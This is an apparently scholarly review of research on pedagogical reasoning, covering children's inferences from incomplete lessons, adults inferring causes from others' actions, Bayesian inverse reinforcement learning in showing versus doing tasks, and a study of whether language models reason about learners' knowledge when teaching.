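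The effect did not appear in an online study. In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) showed 114 children aged three to seven videos of a teacher demonstrating one virtual toy and of another adult setting off a different one by accident. The children made 18 per cent of their clicks on the demonstrated function after the lesson and 20 per cent after the accident. This small difference was the opposite of what was expected, and one that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. One explanation Bass and colleagues suggest is that children may doubt an accident that somebody recorded and then repeated. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They could have checked it directly by asking the children whether each adult had known what the toy did.

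### Do children mind an incomplete lesson?

A child who treats a lesson as complete will draw a false conclusion if the teacher leaves something out. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, asked whether children think less of a teacher who does this. Six- and seven-year-olds first found out for themselves what a toy did, then watched a puppet teach another puppet one of its functions. They rated the teacher lower when the toy had three other functions than when it had only the one taught, although the lesson was identical. In a second experiment, six-year-olds explored a new toy more broadly when the teacher demonstrating it had previously given an incomplete lesson. The ideal-learner account predicts this, because if a teacher shows one function regardless of how many a toy has, the fact that she stops after one is no evidence about whether there are more.

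Younger children judge such teachers less consistently. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) had children watch both kinds of lesson on video and rate each teacher from 0 to 20. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds gave the complete teacher 15 on average and the incomplete one 8, and many explained that he had shown only one thing when there were four. Among 64 four- and five-year-olds, the ratings depended on which lesson came first. Children who saw the complete teacher first gave the incomplete one about 11, while those who saw the incomplete teacher first gave him about 15 and did not rate the complete one reliably higher. Yet when another 32 four-year-olds watched both lessons and then chose the better teacher, 23 picked the complete one.

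Gweon and Asaba compare this to how young children understand the word "some". Children often accept "the boy ate some cookies" when he ate them all, but they reject it more often once someone has reminded them that the speaker could have said "all". Similarly, they may not think of a fuller lesson until they have seen one.

Children young enough to have trouble imagining a better lesson still play as if the lesson they got was complete. This does not fit easily with the ideal-learner account, in which a child concludes that a toy has no light because the teacher would have shown it. Children may be able to make that inference without being able to use the same reasoning to judge a teacher. Their narrow play may also have a simpler explanation. Shneidman and colleagues point out that children could conclude from a lesson that the toy does only one thing, that this is the best thing it does,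 or that this is the only way they are allowed to play with it. Any of these conclusions would lead them to explore less. Asking children, before they touch the toy, to guess whether its other parts do anything would help distinguish the belief that it does only one thing from the other two.

### The price of efficient teaching

The inference that makes a lesson efficient also discourages children from looking further. A child who trusts the teacher doesn't waste time on parts that do nothing, but also misses any function the teacher didn't know about or had no time to show. Bonawitz and colleagues deliberately gave children an incomplete lesson, whereas a teacher with enough time would have shown all four functions, leaving little to discover. But Bonawitz and colleagues regard the trade-off as general, because even an expert can't show what nobody has discovered yet. As one remedy, they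 suggest letting children explore before teaching them.

In their data, children who had a teacher found fewer extra functions than the baseline group, but it is less clear whether they knew less overall. The score leaves out the squeak, which they already knew about. Counting it, they knew an average of 1.72 functions. The baseline group found an average of 1.15 other functions, so they would have known more only if over 57 per cent of them had found the squeak themselves. The paper doesn't report how many did. In Shneidman and colleagues' baseline group, only two of 18 toddlers found the beeper, so a lesson can be well worth the lost exploration when the function is hard to find.

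Teaching may also limit exploration less if the child makes the first discovery. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with another toy with four functions. After an adult demonstrated one function and said this was how to play with the toy, children tried 4.4 kinds of action, compared with 6.2 after an interrupted demonstration. Other children found a function themselves before the adult said the same thing. They spent about as much of their time on that function as the children who had seen a demonstration, but they tried 5.8 kinds of action, not reliably fewer than the baseline group did.

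Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can work together. Their result also fits the ideal-learner account, although they present that account as implying the opposite. When the child happens to find the squeak first, the teacher hasn't chosen it from everything the toy can do, so the child can infer little from her comment about whether the toy also has a light.

The evidence for this difference is mixed, however. In another analysis of the same children, the adult's comment best predicted how many actions they tried, and accounting for who had found the function did not improve the prediction. The researchers also replaced ten children who would not or could not find a function on their own. These children might have gained most from a demonstration.

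## What adults infer about causes from another person's actions

The adult who demonstrated the musical toy named each action as she did it, so the children could tell where one ended and the next began. She also told them whether she knew how the toy worked. Someone watching a stranger use an unfamiliar coffee machine has to divide continuous movement into separate actions and guess what the stranger knows. Researchers have studied how adults deal with each of these problems, though mostly one at a time.

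### Finding the actions in a stream of movement

Someone arriving home may put down the shopping, fumble for a key, turn it in the lock and then turn the doorknob. To learn how the door opens, a watcher must work out which movements form a single action and which actions are needed to open it. Even with only four kinds of movement, 1,364 different sequences of up to five movements could be the cause.

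Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action*, argue that people narrow down which movements form an action and which actions cause an effect by working out both together. Movements that regularly follow one another probably form one action, much as syllables that do so probably form a word. A sequence of movements that reliably comes before an effect is probably an action too.

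Their model adapts an earlier model of how learners find words in continuous speech. It assumes that a person produces the stream of behavior by choosing whole actions, one after another. After n actions, the next is new with probability α₀/(n + α₀) and repeats a particular earlier action w with probability n_w/(n + α₀), where n_w is the number of times w has occurred. A larger α₀ makes new actions more likely. If α₀ is 3 and nine actions have occurred, the next has a 1/4 chance of being new and a 1/2 chance of repeating an action that has occurred six times.

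A new action consists of movements picked at random, and its length l has the probability

p(l) = p#(1 − p#)^(l − 1)

where p# is the chance of stopping after each movement. In most of their simulations Buchsbaum and colleagues set p# at 0.99, which gives a three-movement action a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. Repetition easily overcomes this. Suppose twelve movements always occur in the same four groups of three. If each group is an action, producing the next three movements takes one choice out of four. If each movement is a separate action, it takes three choices out of twelve, with a combined probability of 1/1,728. The grouping therefore makes every further set of three movements 432 times as probable, while the penalty for length applies only once per action.

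The model then adds effects. Each new action has a small probability, π, of being a cause. An effect follows a cause with a high probability, ω, and appears anywhere else, including the middle of an action, with a very low probability, ε. An effect is therefore unlikely to keep occurring halfway through an action, so a reliable effect suggests that an action has just ended.

In the model, how often an action has occurred determines how likely it is to occur again, whether or not it causes anything. The model therefore treats the actor as an unknowing demonstrator. It links actions to causes only by assuming that nothing less than a whole action can be a cause. Buchsbaum and colleagues say that the model implicitly reflects the fact that people act intentionally, but it does so only in this limited sense.

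### Four experiments with a bottle

To test these ideas on adults, Buchsbaum and colleagues used clips, each about a second long, of someone handling a bottle, such as by wiping the top, looking inside or shaking it. They joined twelve clips into four arbitrary actions of three movements each, then strung the actions together into a 23-minute video. Within an action, each movement always led to the same next one, but when an action ended, any of the other three actions could follow. This difference in predictability was the only clue to where one action ended and the next began.

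In the first experiment, 43 students watched the video, then pressed a key during a new ten-minute sequence of the same actions whenever they thought a meaningful unit had ended. Random presses would have fallen at the end of an action a third of the time. The students' presses did so 48 per cent of the time, and those of 36 adults who did the task online did so 41 per cent of the time. Only 21 of the 43 students individually did reliably better than chance.

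Pooling the online participants' answers helped. Of the places where unusually many of them pressed the key, 77 per cent were true boundaries, but these places included only 42 per cent of all the boundaries. When Buchsbaum and colleagues pooled only the answers of people who had individually beaten chance, the figures rose to 91 and 62.5 per cent. But selecting people for their success on the same task would by itself raise the figures.

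The second experiment tested whether people expect such groupings to cause things. Before the video, some students learned that certain actions made the bottle play a musical sound, but that they would watch with the sound off. They later rated the four actions as more likely causes than sequences that crossed the boundary between two actions or sequences that had never occurred. Other students rated the actions as going together better than those sequences. The particular movements can't explain these ratings, because the sequences that were actions in one version of the video were the ones that never occurred in the other.

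The strength of the evidence for the causal ratings is a little unclear. Both the 2015 paper and an earlier account of the same data, *Learning from Actions and their Consequences* (Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues, 2009), report a test statistic of 2.36 for the main comparison and a probability below 1 per cent. That statistic corresponds to a probability of about 2.5 per cent, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The overall difference among the three kinds of sequence was highly reliable.

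In the third experiment, four movements appeared in all 24 possible sequences of three about equally often, so repetition no longer gave a clue. Instead, a cartoon sound followed just one of the sequences. Students rated that sequence just below 7 out of 7 as a cause, and the others slightly below 2, even those with the same three movements in a different order. A separate group rated the movements in that sequence as going together better than those in the others, and a third group found the sequence no more familiar than the others.

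In a follow-up, 53 students rated how likely they would be to use sequences of one to five movements to make the sound. They preferred the full three-movement sequence that caused the sound to its last one or two movements alone, but rated it no higher than longer sequences that began with one or two useless movements. They apparently knew which three movements were enough but, like many of the children who copied useless steps, were still willing to perform extra ones.

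### When repetition and effects conflict

The fourth experiment is the most important test of the claim that people identify actions and infer causes together. Buchsbaum and colleagues reused the video with four repeated actions, but now a sound followed a sequence that straddled two of them. People who identified the actions first and looked for causes afterwards would miss this sequence, because it wasn't one of the actions they had found. If they looked only at effects, they would have no reason to prefer the repeated actions to any other sequence that wasn't followed by the sound.

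The 171 students correctly rated the straddling sequence as by far the most likely cause. They also rated it as going together better than other sequences that straddled two actions, and about as well as the repeated actions. The sound had evidently changed what they saw as one action. The model similarly included the straddling sequence among its inferred actions with a probability between 0.5 and 1, depending on the settings, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 for the others.

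The students also rated the repeated actions as more likely causes than the other silent sequences. Buchsbaum and colleagues treat this as further support for the model, but it does not seem to follow from the equations. Each action occurred 90 times without a sound at the end. Even with the settings that most favour weak causes, the probability that such an action was a cause would be far below one in a billion. The model's ratings for these actions should therefore be no higher than for the other silent sequences. Perhaps students were unsure what they had heard over 23 minutes, or let their sense of which actions went together affect their judgement of what caused the sound. The experiment shows that both kinds of evidence influence people, but not that people combine them as an ideal learner would.

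The model also has advantages over a real observer. Its input is a string of letters, one for each movement, so it doesn't have to identify the smallest units. It can also process the whole video at once, while people have to remember it. The model assumes that grouping movements differently can change their effect, as regrouping syllables can change a word. This is often false of physical causes. For example, turning on an oven and putting in a cake will bake the cake even if two people do these steps separately.

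### From a choice to a belief to the world

Once a watcher has picked out the actions, the actor's reasons for choosing them can also be evidence about causes. Goodman and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in a nursery for genetically engineered plants. A coworker pours a yellow liquid and a blue liquid at the same time on some almost dead flowers of a kind the reader has never seen. By the end of the day, the flowers are growing again.

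As with the tap and the dial, the outcome alone can't show whether the flowers needed both liquids. But the coworker presumably wanted to save them, and adding a second liquid takes extra effort. If he had thought the yellow liquid was enough, he would probably have left out the blue. So he probably believed the flowers needed both, and since tending plants is his job, he is probably right.

In the model, the actor weighs the reward for reaching a goal against the cost of each action. The probability that he chooses action a, if h is true and his goal is g, is

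p(a|h,g) ∝ exp(β × expected value of a)

Here β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how strongly he favours better actions. At zero he chooses at random, and at high values he nearly always takes the best option. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer h and g together:

p(h,g|a,e) ∝ p(e|h,a) p(a|h,g) p(h) p(g)

The same h appears in the first two factors. In p(e|h,a), it describes how the flowers really work, and in p(a|h,g), it describes how the coworker thinks they work. Using one symbol for both means assuming that he is right. A model that uses causal evidence alone omits the terms about him, leaving only p(e|h,a) p(h).

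Goodman and colleagues' illustrations use a reward of 6, a cost of 1 per action and a probability of 0.85 that a true cause works. We can add a β of 1, a coworker who certainly wants to revive the flowers, and equal priors for four hypotheses: only yellow works, only blue works, either one is enough, or the flowers need both. If only yellow works, pouring yellow is worth 0.85 × 6 − 1 = 4.1 to him. Pouring both is worth 3.1, pouring only blue is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. He therefore pours both with probability

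e^3.1 ÷ (e^4.1 + e^3.1 + e^−1 + e^0) = 0.26

The probability is also 0.26 if only blue works, but 0.28 if either is enough and 0.93 if the flowers need both. After seeing him pour both and the flowers recover, the learner gives "both needed" a probability of 0.52. A learner using causal evidence alone gives it 0.24 and slightly prefers "either is enough", because two causes that can each work alone make a recovery more likely.

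### Betting on the cause

Goodman and colleagues gave fifteen people at MIT nine stories of this kind, with mechanical, biological and chemical settings. After each story, participants divided $100 in bets among five explanations: the first action alone, the second alone, either one, both together, or neither. When a knowledgeable person had performed both actions, participants bet more on "both together" than on any other explanation. The model predicts this preference, which would not follow from the causal evidence alone.

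In another version, the coworker is away, and the reader finds the same two liquids among his supplies and pours them on the flowers. The flowers recover as before, but the person choosing the liquids is no longer an expert. Participants bet less on "both together" than in the first version, and no longer bet reliably more on it than on "either". The expert's influence may not have been removed completely, because the liquids came from his supplies and some participants seem to have imagined that they themselves knew what they were doing. Both problems would make the two versions more alike, so they can't easily explain why the bets differed. The statistics are a bigger concern, because each comparison treats 45 bets as independent although fifteen people made three each.

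In a third version, the coworker drinks the yellow liquid while pouring the blue one on the flowers. Bets on "both together" fell again, presumably because drinking a liquid is unlikely to help a plant. Participants also rated how plausible each action was as a cause. Across the two versions with a coworker, these ratings accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in bets on "both together". The figure is high partly because Goodman and colleagues designed the versions to differ in plausibility. It was about 21 per cent within one version and about 31 per cent within the other.

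Goodman and colleagues take this gradual relationship as evidence against the automatic account of overimitation, in which only a limit such as a lack of physical contact switches the process off. They suggest that children copy useless steps because they have weaker prior beliefs than adults about how things work. But an on-off process could also look gradual across a group if people drew the limit in different places. To tell a gradual process from an on-off one, an experimenter would need many judgements from the same person.

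### A human, a vacuum robot and a door

Teo and Ong (2021), in *Learning from Agentic Actions*, extended the model to sequences of actions and tested it with animated scenes. In one scene, a man approaches a closed metal door, then pushes a blue box and a pink box, which beep and flash. Nine seconds after he pushes the pink box, the door opens and he goes through. In another, a vacuum robot makes the same movements. In a third, the man pushes the blue box and the robot pushes the pink one. Each of the 171 participants watched one scene and rated how likely various explanations were.

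People who had watched the man were more likely than those who had watched the robot to think that pushing blue and then pink had opened the door. This fits the idea that the man planned the sequence and the robot only carried it out, but the evidence is weak. A difference that large would arise by chance 4.8 per cent of the time, and ratings for "both boxes", with no mention of order, did not differ reliably among the three scenes. The human actor therefore had more effect on whether people thought the order mattered than on whether they thought both boxes mattered.

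The difference was also small because people thought the robot acted with intent. They rated its intention to open the door at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for the man. When the man and the robot appeared together and the man pushed only the blue box, participants were clearly more likely to think that the blue box alone had opened the door than those who had watched him push both boxes. This result is stronger evidence that people pay attention to who performs each action.

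The model fitted the ratings for the man well, but the version that treats actions as unintentional did not fit the ratings for the robot. Teo and Ong then mixed the intentional and unintentional versions and set the mixture at 0.9 to match the ratings. For the scene with two actors, they added the possibility that the robot was helping the man and gave it a weight of 0.7, also to fit the data. Both changes are reasonable, but Teo and Ong made them after the simpler models had failed, so the improved fits are not independent evidence for the changes.

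Teo and Ong acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to think everything they saw someone do was necessary. In all three scenes, participants rated explanations involving both boxes highest, even when different actors pushed them. This tendency could also explain why the MIT participants still leaned towards "both together" when they imagined pouring unfamiliar liquids themselves. It could not by itself explain why they leaned further that way when the coworker was pouring.

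### When the actor is mistaken or has another aim

The inference from choices to causes can fail in two ways. A misinformed coworker's choice shows what he believes, but his belief doesn't indicate what the flowers need. If a coworker has another aim, such as emptying two old bottles, his choice may reveal nothing about his beliefs. The nursery example shows how much a learner should allow for these possibilities. The third row of the table covers an uninformed coworker, who is assumed to be equally likely to believe any of the four hypotheses. The fourth covers a coworker who wants to empty the bottles, and who is assumed to always pour both.

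| What the learner assumes about the coworker | Belief that the flowers need both liquids |
|---|---|
| Nothing (causal evidence alone) | 0.24 |
| He wants to revive the flowers and knows how | 0.52 |
| He wants to revive them, but there is an even chance that he is uninformed | 0.38 |
| He knows how, but there is an even chance that he only wants to empty the bottles | 0.33 |

Shafto and colleagues write that even a guess about someone's goal is often enough to infer what that person knows. In the last row, however, a 50% chance that the demonstrator has another aim removes about two thirds of what the learner would gain from watching an expert, because that aim would explain pouring both liquids even better than wanting to save the flowers would.

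The experiments described so far vary these conditions only in part. The bottle videos were designed to show no larger goal, and the students learned nothing about what the actor knew. Goodman and colleagues replaced an expert with someone uninformed, but never with an expert who was wrong. Their story about drinking the yellow liquid may have accidentally changed the coworker's apparent aim, since he might have been thirsty. If so, bets on "both together" could have fallen partly for that reason and partly because drinking seemed an implausible cause. In Teo and Ong's scenes, both actors seem to want the door open, and nothing suggests that either is mistaken.

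Later work does vary how far a learner should trust the actor. In the four experiments of *Reasoning About Social Sources to Learn From Actions and Outcomes* (2017), participants had their own direct evidence to weigh against another person's choices, and the researchers varied that person's knowledge, confidence and reliability. Participants' conclusions were consistent with the predictions of a model that takes these qualities into account. Goodman and colleagues also cite a 2008 study in which preschoolers treated a person's deliberate actions as better evidence about causes when that person was knowledgeable.

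These qualities all concern whether the person is likely to be right, not what the person wants. A version of the nursery story in which the coworker is clearing out a cupboard would directly test whether readers consider his goal. If they still bet mainly on "both together", a general tendency to treat every action as necessary would explain their bets better than an inference from his choice.

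## Doing a task and showing it on a coloured grid

In the nursery story, readers know what the coworker wants and have to work out what the flowers need. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner usually knows how the world responds to each action and has to work out what the demonstrator wants instead. Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is just doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) examines how people act when they are trying to show someone a task, and whether a machine that assumes they are just doing it can still learn from them.

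### From rewards to actions and back

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, such as the squares of a grid, a set of actions for each state, and a rule for which state comes next. A reward function R gives each state a number of points, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the total the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. If each action has only one possible result, s′, then

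Q(s,a) = R(s′) + γ × (highest value of Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′)

and the last term is zero once the task has ended.

To allow for mistakes, the learner assumes the same noisy choice rule as in the nursery example:

p(a|s,R) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Ho and colleagues write the rationality coefficient β as 1/λ. They call λ an inverse temperature, but it acts as a temperature because raising it makes choices more random.

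A path j is a series of states and actions. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so Bayes' rule gives

p(R|j) ∝ p(R) × (product of p(a|s,R) over every step of the path)

This is Bayesian IRL, with the noisy choice rule as the demonstrator model.

Suppose a walker can reach a goal by two equally short routes, one across a harmless white square and one across an orange square. The learner thinks orange is equally likely to be harmless or to lose the walker 2 points. With β = 1, the walker will cross orange half the time if it is harmless, but only 12 per cent of the time if it isn't. Seeing the walker cross orange therefore raises the learner's belief that it is harmless from 50 to 81 per cent, while seeing the walker choose white lowers it to 36 per cent. A walker who knows that orange is harmless, and only wants to reach the goal, will still choose white half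 the time. This would make the learner less sure that orange is harmless, so a walker who wants the learner to know has a reason to choose orange.

### Choosing a path for its effect on the observer

Ho and colleagues' model of showing applies the pedagogical demonstrator's rule to paths:

p_show(j|R) ∝ p_observe(R|j)^α

The term p_observe is the belief that a literal learner, who assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task, would reach through Bayesian IRL. As before, α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best demonstration. The rule has no separate term for points lost along the way, so the teacher is not penalised for a detour that helps the observer. To keep the list of paths finite, Ho and colleagues limit path length and leave out paths that someone doing the task would be extremely unlikely to take.

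They prove in a small case that this teacher prefers the less ambiguous of two equally short paths. The grid is three squares wide and two high. We can place the start in the middle of the bottom row and the possible goals, X and Y, in the top left and top right corners. The outer path to X goes left and then up, and the inner path goes up and then left. The proof begins with two inequalities. Someone heading for X is at least as likely to take the outer path (probability a) as the inner one (b). Someone heading for Y is more likely to end up at X by the inner path (c) than by the outer one (d), because going left first would take them further from Y.

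It follows that ac > bd. Adding ab to both sides gives a(b + c) > b(a + d), and therefore

a/(a + d) > b/(b + c)

With equal priors, the left side is the observer's belief in X after seeing the outer path, and the right side is that belief after seeing the inner path. The teacher chooses paths according to these beliefs, so favours the outer one.

The proof shows which path the teacher prefers, but not how strongly. If a walker takes one of the best moves 80 per cent of the time and otherwise moves in any of the four directions at random, the outer path brings the observer's belief in X to 99 per cent and the inner path brings it to 94 per cent. A teacher with α = 1 would barely prefer the outer path, choosing it 50 per cent of the time and the inner one 47 per cent. With α = 10, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent.

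Ho and colleagues say that the two inequalities also hold under the noisy choice rule, but this seems to depend on the details. Suppose reaching the wrong goal ends the task without any points. Someone who goes up and then left has turned down Y when it was one step away, which is strong evidence for X. With a goal worth 1 point and the paper's discount of 0.99, the inner path is the better evidence at any value of β. The experiments don't rely on the proof, because Ho and colleagues calculated the model's predictions directly for the grids they used.

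### How people show a goal or a colour

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 59. Players moved around a grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &, and knew which one held the reward. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the showing group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. To reach &, for example, a player could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also looks like heading for #, so the model predicts that someone showing the way to & will go up first.

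Reaching a goal already reveals which one the player wanted, but players still took the clearer path more often when showing. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. When Ho and colleagues looked at the paths, they noticed that some players also swerved on the way to #, which the model had not predicted. They suggest that swerving may signal a wish to head straight for the goal.

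| Measure | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: clearer entries to % and & (out of 3) | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| First experiment: swerving paths to # | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Second experiment: variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Second experiment: share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Second experiment: squares revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The paper scores both goals, % and &, out of 3, but its published list of trials includes & only twice. If the list is correct, players took the clearer path on 58 per cent of trials for each goal, and the reported difference between % and & disappears. This does not affect the comparison between showing and doing.

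The second experiment used coloured tiles whose values an observer could apply to other grids. White tiles were always harmless, and a yellow tile was the goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Sixty people took part, and Ho and colleagues analysed data from 58, with 29 in each group. All participants first practised discovering the value of each colour and using it on a new grid. Then they played a round with each reward function, knowing which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that another person would watch them and apply the lesson to a different grid.

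The doing group mostly took efficient routes. The showing group visited more kinds of safe tile, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and often looped back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. The paper's standard errors for this looping imply a test statistic about twice the one it reports, but either value would be unlikely to arise by chance. Extra steps on safe tiles lost no points, and the two groups earned about the same.

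### What a literal learner makes of a loop

Someone who only wants to reach the goal has no reason to step off an orange tile and back onto it. If the learner assumed a perfectly efficient demonstrator, a path with such a loop would have zero probability under every reward function, and the learner could not apply Bayes' rule. With the noisy choice rule, the loop is unlikely but possible. Stepping back is about equally unlikely whether or not orange is safe, so that step barely changes the learner's belief, but each return to orange counts as a new choice. In the example with two routes, if every crossing is a choice between orange and an equally good white square, a second crossing raises the learner's belief that orange is safe from 81 to 95 per cent, and a third to 99 per cent.

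This assumes that mistakes are independent, but a person who has forgotten that orange loses points will probably go on forgetting. Still, it explains how a learner can learn from a loop without knowing that anyone is teaching.

Ho and colleagues tested this with maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is doing the task and searches for the tile values that make the observed path most probable. Its estimates were closer to the true values when it was given showing paths than when it was given doing paths, whether the paths came from people or from the models.

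One reason may be that the algorithm resembles the observer the model's teacher has in mind. Another is that Ho and colleagues allowed only the goal tile to have a positive value. Otherwise, the algorithm could have explained repeated visits to orange by giving orange a positive value. Because the restriction rules out the most obvious wrong lesson from a loop, the result does not show that loops are safe for IRL in general. The result is also ten years old and comes from one small grid whose relevant features the algorithm already had, so it is a poor guide to current methods.

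### Planning for someone else's beliefs

The 2016 model can't say how much a teacher would give up to be clear. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, corrected this by adding the observer's belief to the reward. At each step, the demonstrator receives

task reward + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the truth)

where κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. The demonstrator plans ahead with both parts in mind. This also gives a better account of looping. A player who returns to the same square is not in the same situation as before, because the observer now believes something different.

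Ho and colleagues then showed the 464 paths from the second experiment to new people, who each watched one and judged which colours were safe. Some were also told that the player was trying to show them which were safe. The paper reports that accuracy increased "by 1.5 times" when the player had been showing the task rather than just doing it, and by 1.14 times when observers received the instructions, but these are ratios of odds. If observers would otherwise have judged 80 per cent of the colours correctly, watching a player who was showing the task would raise this to about 86 per cent, and the instructions alone would raise it to about 82.

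With the musical toy, by contrast, changing the adult's script clearly changed what children copied, even though the actions were identical. Adults watching the grid may have needed less help because they could tell from a strange path that the player was teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021) fed the same paths to a model observer without specifying whether the player was teaching, and it assigned teaching a higher probability after the showing paths.

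That article's first experiment is a new analysis of the earlier coloured-tile data, not a replication. Its second experiment is new and includes 80 players. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile they landed on. A green "jumper" tile sometimes moved a player two squares instead of one, which let them jump over a red tile. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter. Players in the showing group had to convey which kind they had.

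If observers only count how often a jump succeeds, a teacher should jump often but has no reason to jump next to a red tile. If observers also think about why the player jumped, a risky jump is informative even when it fails, because a player who knew that the jumpers were weak would probably not have tried it. Players who were showing the task made about 0.7 more jumps per round than players who were only doing it, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. The players who were showing apparently expected observers to consider what a player knew as well as how the jumps turned out.

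Another 320 people watched these games. Their odds of answering correctly were more than twice as high when the player was showing the task rather than just doing it, but telling them that the player was teaching had no detectable effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that offering only two answers left little room for such an effect.

The model of showing also fit the doing group in this experiment better than a model of efficient play did, although nobody had asked that group to teach. Some of its advantage may therefore come from its extra adjustable values. But it improved the fit far more for the showing group, and this difference between the groups is better evidence for the model than its fit to either group alone.

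### Literal and pragmatic readings of an adult

Ho and colleagues also use their model to interpret earlier studies of children. They contrast the literal learner with a pragmatic learner, who assumes that the demonstrator is planning with a literal learner's beliefs in mind and so uses p_show instead of the probability of doing.

In a 2012 study by Butler and Markman, an adult who was tidying up put a wooden block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. Four-year-olds explored similar blocks more if the adult had first told them to watch. If he put the block there deliberately but without addressing them, they explored no more than children who had seen him drop it. A literal learner would see putting the block on the paperclips as an unexplained lapse in tidying, much like dropping it, while a pragmatic learner can explain it as a lesson about magnetism.

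The model also covers experiments in which infants copied an adult who lit a lamp with their head. In a 2013 experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, infants copied the head touch at different rates depending on whether the adult's hands were free, but only if the adult had first communicated with them. In the model, a pragmatic learner draws stronger conclusions than a literal one from the same act. If the adult's hands are free, the lesson is to use the head, but if they are occupied, the lesson is to turn on the light, which the infant would normally do by hand.

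Ho and colleagues wrote these models after the results were known, and the models only have to match the general pattern of those results. The models show that the findings are compatible with one account of communication, but they do not settle the disputes about blankets, balance and distraction in the lamp experiments.

### Do language models consider what a learner knows?

In the grid experiments, the teacher has to think about what an observer will conclude. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested whether language models do something similar. (To mentalize is to reason about what someone else knows or wants.) The models chose a fact to tell a learner rather than performing a demonstration.

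The teacher sees a network of points connected by one-way links, with a reward at each point. The learner knows only some of the links and has taken the best route it knows from top to bottom. The teacher sees this route and may reveal one link. In an example from the instructions, the learner goes from point 5 to point 8, which is worth 1, even though point 7 is equally close and worth 3. The learner evidently doesn't know about the link from 5 to 7, and revealing it would raise the learner's total from 4 to 6.

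The ideal teacher in this task uses the learner's route to infer which links it knows. If K is a possible set of known links and V(K) is the best total the learner can earn with them, the value of revealing link x is

U(x) = sum over all K of P(K|route) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

Harootonian and colleagues compared this teacher with several simpler ones. One treats every K that makes the route possible as equally likely, even if a learner with that K could have chosen a better route. Another ignores the route. A third adds the rewards at the two ends of each link and favours the highest sum. Others favour links near the bottom or links on generally profitable routes. For every teacher, the probability of choosing a link rises with exp(βU), as in the noisy choice rule.

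*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, the 2025 study the task comes from, found that some participants' choices fit the ideal teacher and others' fit a simpler rule. Harootonian and colleagues gave the same networks to twelve language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually running each model 30 to 40 times. Most models scored close to the ideal teacher, which also best described most models' choices. Networks that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too, with correlations of about 0.76 to 0.89 for seven of the models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no reliable correlation.

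The runs are not equivalent to 30 or 40 people, because the researchers turned off random sampling for most of the models, so the runs differed mainly in the order of the networks. The researchers also told the models in the instructions that the learner had taken the best route it knew, and gave them worked examples of good advice, so the models did not have to work out for themselves that a learner's choices reveal what it knows.

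During training in a second experiment, some teachers first had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know, and then give advice. This step had helped people, and the benefit lasted after it was removed. The language models generally marked sensible links, but their later advice did not reliably improve. Some models gave worse advice when they marked the links with the largest rewards instead.

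Prompting the models to work out what the learner knew might have been redundant if they were already doing so and using the answer, since most already scored well. But the result is equally consistent with the models never representing the learner's knowledge. Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have matched the ideal teacher by learning to go directly from routes and rewards to good advice. They propose testing models on networks where such shortcuts fail, and with learners who choose their routes in unfamiliar ways.

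## A robot that misjudges whether a person is teaching

On the coloured grid, people who were showing a task took different paths from people who were only doing it. A household robot watching its owner may not know which the owner is doing. Someone carrying cups to the dishwasher might be tidying up or might be demonstrating where cups belong. The robot can interpret the movements literally, assuming the person is only doing the task, or pragmatically, assuming the person is teaching it. This makes four combinations of person and robot, and in two of them the robot is wrong about the person.

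### Four combinations

Suppose a person wants either X or Y, with equal probability. Two routes lead to X, one shared with Y and one distinctive. Someone who is only doing the task and wants X takes each route half the time, while someone who wants Y always takes the shared one. The distinctive route reveals X to any learner, so the learners differ only in what they make of the shared route. After seeing it, a literal learner gives X a probability of

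(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

A teacher chooses each route with probability proportional to how strongly a literal learner would believe in the true goal after seeing it. When the goal is X, that belief is 1/3 after the shared route and 1 after the distinctive one, so the teacher takes the shared route with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A pragmatic learner who sees the shared route therefore gives X a probability of (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 1/5.

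We can compare the combinations by scoring each learner on the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes lower the score most. For example, the average score with a doer and a literal learner is 1/4 × ln(1/3) + 1/2 × ln(2/3) = −0.477.

| Person | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | −0.477 | −0.514 |
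| Teaching the task | −0.340 | −0.313 |

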